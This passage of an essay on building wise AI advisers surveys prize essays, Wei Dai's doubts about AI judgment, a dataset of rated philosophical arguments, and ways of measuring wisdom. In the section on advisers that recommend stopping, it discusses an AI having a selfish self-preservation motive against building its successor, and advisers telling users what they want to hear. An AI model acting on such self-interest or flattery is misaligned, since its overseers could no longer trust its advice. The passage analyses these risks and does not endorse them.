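Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000. A chess player can calculate a move, or recognise a good one from thousands of earlier games. Laine called the first *direct optimisation* and the second *amortised optimisation*, and argued that much of wisdom is amortised. Stored experience is most useful when the world changes slowly, so he expected it to matter less as AI speeds up change. Manley objected that following stored experience is only sometimes wise. Two people may make the same arrow by copying an old method, one because they know that generations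 of archers improved it and the other out of superstition, but only the first has a good reason to expect the arrow to fly well.

Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for trying to define philosophy and wisdom precisely enough to automate them. He described philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately. He described wisdom as rules of thumb for choosing between other rules of thumb by predicting what would happen to someone who followed them. Nguyen thought he made many of his claims without arguing for them, and Saad thought he should have been more cautious, given how little familiarity with philosophy he showed.

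Gabriel Recchia's $3,000 prize-winner was the most practical of the top entries. He wanted people to build datasets for training and testing AI on skills such as spotting errors and noticing misleading statements. Nguyen found the idea promising but not very original. Saad thought the field needed more plain proposals like this one, and pointed out that philosophers could already help with it.

Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, argued against the whole aim. He understood wisdom as intuition that is easy to state and hard to justify, so people would have to take a wise AI's advice on faith. He preferred careful systems whose reasons people could check. Manley recommended Delaney's essay to balance Laine's. The disagreement is partly about what "wisdom" means, but it affects what developers should build. If a system told the hospital's board only "don't close it", the board would have no reasons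 to examine, but if it mentioned the flooded road, they could look that up. Two other runners-up, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, proposed government advisers that answer both the questions officials ask and the ones they should have asked.

### How to train a wise adviser

Chris Leong won $4,000 for essays on wise AI advisers, in which he compared four ways of building them:

- train a system to imitate people whom its developers consider wise
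- train it on human demonstrations of wise advice and on feedback about its answers
- work out what wisdom is in principle, then build a system that follows those principles
- give decision-makers a large number of wise sayings and stories, and hope that some of them help.

Leong originally argued for imitation, but the judges were more impressed by the comparison, and he later emphasised imitation less. Imitation and feedback both require someone to recognise wisdom before training starts. A company that misjudged whom to imitate would build that mistake into its product.

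His other essay discussed a *wisdom explosion*, an analogue of the intelligence explosion in which gains in wisdom lead to further gains. He thought this was plausible and that it seemed a better goal. He later planned a project on it for AI Safety Camp, a programme where people try out safety research.

In "Imagining and Building Wise Machines", also from 2024, Samuel Johnson, Yoshua Bengio, Igor Grossmann and colleagues described what wise people do, rather than picking out who is wise. When a problem is too ambiguous, new or complicated to solve by calculation, people use rules of thumb and stories, and they need *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and direct their own thinking, to choose between them. Johnson and colleagues thought AI developers had neglected metacognition. They listed six strategies, which the table applies to the hospital.

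| Strategy | What it involves | What the adviser might do |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | Admit that it has no data on rural closures |
| Epistemic deference | Relying on others who know more | Ask the ambulance crews |
| Scenario flexibility | Imagining several ways things could go | Consider a winter in which the road floods |
| Context adaptability | Noticing how this case differs from others | Point out that the earlier closures were in cities |
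| Perspective seeking | Looking for other people's views | Find out what local patients fear |
| Viewpoint balancing | Weighing conflicting interests | Set the savings against longer journeys |

These six habits would have greatly improved the advice, and they give developers something more definite to work on than "be wise". But an adviser could have all six and still serve the director's aim, for example by using its understanding of patients' fears to find the best moment to avoid them.

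Carlsmith dealt more directly with aims in a 2026 essay. He argued that AI systems will meet situations very unlike their training, where nobody has told them how familiar ideas such as consent or harm apply. People can't settle every such question in advance, so he wanted AI that does philosophy in a way people would endorse after careful thought. He expected advanced systems to be able to do this, and worried more about whether they would be inclined to. Wei Dai had earlier doubted that the ability would arrive in time.

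### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

Stuhlmüller, who had judged the essays, asked in an October 2025 talk whether AI would make people wise enough in time. He thought superintelligence might come only 6 to 12 months after AI matched human abilities and began to speed up its own development. The written version, Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, divides the work into *raising the floor*, which means improving everyone's reasoning, and *raising the ceiling*, which means helping people understand more than anyone does now.

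To raise the floor, he favoured context notes across the web and public tests of how AI models reason, both of which Forethought later included in its designs. He was surprised that so few such tests existed, and wanted one to measure how often a model avoids a clear claim by using phrases such as "a real plausibility", which could mean almost anything. He also complained that models dropped a view as soon as a user asked whether they had considered some argument.

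One of his examples of raising the ceiling was a project to automate the work of think tanks. An analyst studying Kenya's future might list social, economic and technological factors, divide each into parts, and judge how likely and how important every part is. Software, unlike people, can work through such a list without getting tired. Elicit was testing something similar. Given the question of what would happen if California tried to secede, it first asked which sources and outcomes the user cared about, then listed possible results, such as a defeat in court or a negotiated exit, with a probability and timeline for each. Users could click on an entry to see the quotation behind it.

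Whether to raise the floor or the ceiling depends partly on who will make the important decisions. A better tool for a few officials might be enough if they alone decide whether to halt a training run, but not if they need voters' support. Forethought left this question open, but noted that an elite might keep excellent information for itself and deliberately leave everyone else with a distorted picture. A tool that raised only the ceiling would make that easier. Stuhlmüller told his audience that helping people adopt the tools might be the most important work, and invited them to question whether his collection of projects belonged together.

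### Wei Dai's objection

In 2026 Wei Dai raised a more basic doubt in the discussion of Forethought's essay on how AI might improve or damage public understanding. He wrote that AI could already think faster and more cheaply than people and knew more than any of them, but that this had helped surprisingly little outside fields such as coding and mathematics. He still couldn't give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field, ask it to think hard about whether the conclusions were reasonable, and trust the answer. As far as he could tell, this was hardly improving.

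Wei Dai blamed the way developers train models, which works best where a computer can check each answer. Developers can extend this method to other fields where checks are quick and easy, such as engineering, parts of the hard sciences and, in his view, manipulation. Philosophy, long-range strategy and even economics have no such checks, so he expected them to fall further behind. The hospital's adviser would then improve much faster at writing a persuasive case to the board than at working out whether the board should accept it.

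One reader replied that there was reason to expect general reasoning to improve, because models were weak at metacognition, the ability that Johnson and colleagues had emphasised, and researchers were trying several ways to strengthen it. The reader thought success would reduce the plausible nonsense that models produce, but also make them more capable in general.

Another comment on the essay, though not addressed to Wei Dai, suggests a partial answer. People learn almost everything they know about the wider world through long chains of reports, so most public reasoning consists of tracing claims to their sources, checking them and collecting the best arguments on each side. AI can do a great deal of this clerical work without philosophical insight. The same reader thought motivation might be the harder problem, because people who feel threatened tend to say and believe what keeps their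 allies' approval. Propaganda makes this problem worse even when nobody believes it, since people who rightly conclude that they can't tell what is true may stop trying.

This answer works well for a disputed vaccine statistic. It helps less when people know all the facts but disagree about what follows from them, which is where Wei Dai's worry is strongest.

Wei Dai made a related point elsewhere. Current AI needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing, and compensates by training on huge quantities of data. If good judgment in fields with few examples requires AI that learns as efficiently as people, then achieving it would also make AI much more powerful in general, perhaps before the world is ready. The writer he was questioning agreed that something would have to change. Developers could pay for large collections of expert feedback on difficult judgments, or surround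 existing models with procedures that draw better reasoning out of them, as the Future of Life Foundation's competition encouraged people to do. Such procedures needn't make the underlying model more powerful.

Wei Dai's one remaining hope was that training on checkable answers might not work well beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, he thought, developers might have to find another route to general AI, and that route might produce systems that reason about philosophy at least as well as people.

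### An adviser that recommends stopping

The writer whom Wei Dai was questioning had proposed that good AI advisers might prevent an intelligence explosion by warning against it. He imagined systems that governments and companies would use to simulate the effects of policies. A sound system should warn them if an uncontrolled explosion was a likely result. He compared this to the navigation system of a ship on a river with hidden rocks and a waterfall ahead.

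Wei Dai had described a similar possibility, in which an AI system with enough strategic competence might conclude that it wasn't good enough at alignment or philosophy to build its successor safely, and help people arrange a pause. This would appeal most to someone who trusted systems of roughly human ability but feared their successors. David Mannheim, another writer on AI risk, had pointed out that an AI system working on a more powerful one is building its own replacement, which gives it a selfish reason to object.

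Mannheim's point is also a reason to be suspicious of the advice. If a company's own model advised it not to build a successor, the company would want to know whether the model was trying to protect humanity or itself. Comparing rival groups' models, as Shulman suggests, would help, though all the models might share the selfish motive.

Developers might also train the warning away because it would threaten their business, or the adviser might tell its users what they wanted to hear. The writer's remedy was to model the adviser on a doctor, who puts a patient's health ahead of the patient's wishes and also has duties to public health. Such an adviser would have refused to help the hospital director avoid the public.

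The third danger is that different companies would listen to different advisers. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival will stop with probability *q* expects 10*q* from stopping and 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it should stop if *q* is above one-third. Shared advice could easily produce that much confidence. But if one company's adviser estimates that racing alone is worth 12, the company expects 12*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 10*q* + 2 from racing, which is always 2 more than it expects from stopping. It will race whatever it expects its rival to do, and the rival will then have no reason to stop. Shared institutions for testing the advisers' claims, such as structured debates, would make such a split less likely.

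The idea depends on AI becoming good at strategy before it becomes good at building better AI. Wei Dai's own objection implies that AI will become good at building better AI first, because strategy offers very few of the quick tests that are common in AI research.

### How well AI does philosophy

Nguyen then helped build the kind of collection Recchia had recommended. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 criticisms of 442 short positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each criticism by hand. The researchers reasoned that people who can't agree on a conclusion can often agree on the quality of an argument. Nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is the right theory of ethics, for example, but both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness misses the point if the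 defender has limited the claim to finite cases.

One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It runs that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak criticism is that the first premise already makes an "ought" claim, when it only reports what somebody believes. A strong criticism is that the second premise hides a moral claim, because "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs" includes her moral beliefs. Three experts scored the weak criticism between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the strong one between 0.95 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored the weak one 0.9.

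The researchers then measured how often each model ranked a pair of criticisms of the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when the expert saw a bigger difference between the two criticisms.

| Source of ratings | Weighted error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 0.146 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | 0.080 |

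GPT-5's error was less than half that of random ratings, while GPT-4's was barely lower than random. This counts against Wei Dai's impression that judgment is hardly improving. His explanation is supported, though, by the finding that extended "thinking" usually changed a model's error only slightly, and not always for the better. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the skill doesn't carry over.

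The researchers acknowledge that a model could score well by recognising writing style, because the AI-written criticisms were disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. They also acknowledge that the ranking measured agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 criticisms.

Professional philosophers have been harder to impress. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymous philosophical answers and discuss what AI could contribute. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal skill but drew sharper limits around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have discovered a real limit or raised their standard as AI approached it. With so few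 participants and no agreed test of philosophical thinking, it is hard to tell which.

A contest with results due at the end of January 2027 will provide more evidence. *AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and Forethought is funding the $11,000 in prizes. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an attempt to enter by an AI agent calling itself Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words. It emailed Weinberg at the philosophy news site Daily Nous because the rules required a human to supply a real name and handle the entry. The contest will show how good AI philosophy can be when people guide it and choose what to submit, but it will be weaker evidence of the answers a hospital director would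 get in ordinary use.

Strohmaier (2026) wrote in *AI for Philosophy* in October that there was still no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. He found that AI papers, unless heavily revised, tended to be badly written and to dwell on minor technical points. He was optimistic anyway, because an answer in one area of philosophy often depends on several others, and AI can search all of them, formalize published theories and look for counterexamples. He expected the most from areas such as decision theory, where software can verify some of the work. If he is right, Wei Dai's pattern will also appear within philosophy, and the checkable parts will progress faster than ethics.

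Some philosophers are already building tools for decision-makers. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) described Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros hope will provide "philosophy on demand". Pensatura breaks a question into tasks and keeps a permanent record of the arguments. Each entry states its premises and, separately, how they are supposed to support the conclusion, so a later user can accept the premises but challenge the inference. The proof-checking language Lean tests arguments that can be stated formally. For now, the prototype handles philosophical questions about AI research. Its design largely meets Delaney's demand for reasons that people can check.

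### Whether anyone can measure wisdom

Cotton-Barratt's definition of wisdom, avoiding large-scale errors, is hard to test because such errors are rare. If ordinary advice led to disaster in 2% of major decisions and wise advice in 1%, researchers would need to follow roughly 2,300 comparable decisions with each adviser to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A test of Laine's definition, stored experience, might reward a system for following custom, and a test of Johnson's six strategies might reward one just for mentioning them.

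Testing separate skills is more practical, and some of the hospital adviser's faults can be tested this way. Overconfidence is the easiest to test because researchers already know how to measure calibration. To test whether the adviser asks the right questions, they could apply past-casting to old decisions, hiding the outcomes and checking whether the adviser raises the point that turned out to matter. The 2024 competition had similarly suggested testing philosophical ability by holding back known answers. Past-casting would still penalise some good advice. If the road floods one year in ten, most closures would do no visible harm in their first year, so a warning about flooding would look unnecessary.

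These skills belong to tools that already have other names, such as forecasting systems and automated briefings, so "wisdom" adds little here except a reminder to test the skills together. The director's wish to avoid the public is different because no later event will show whether an adviser should have helped with it, and experts who rated the adviser's response would be applying their own view of what a hospital owes its patients. Cooper's method could measure how well the adviser argued against the plan. But whether the adviser should raise its objection with the director, tell the board or refuse to help depends on whom it works for, and its developers have to settle that before anyone can score its response.
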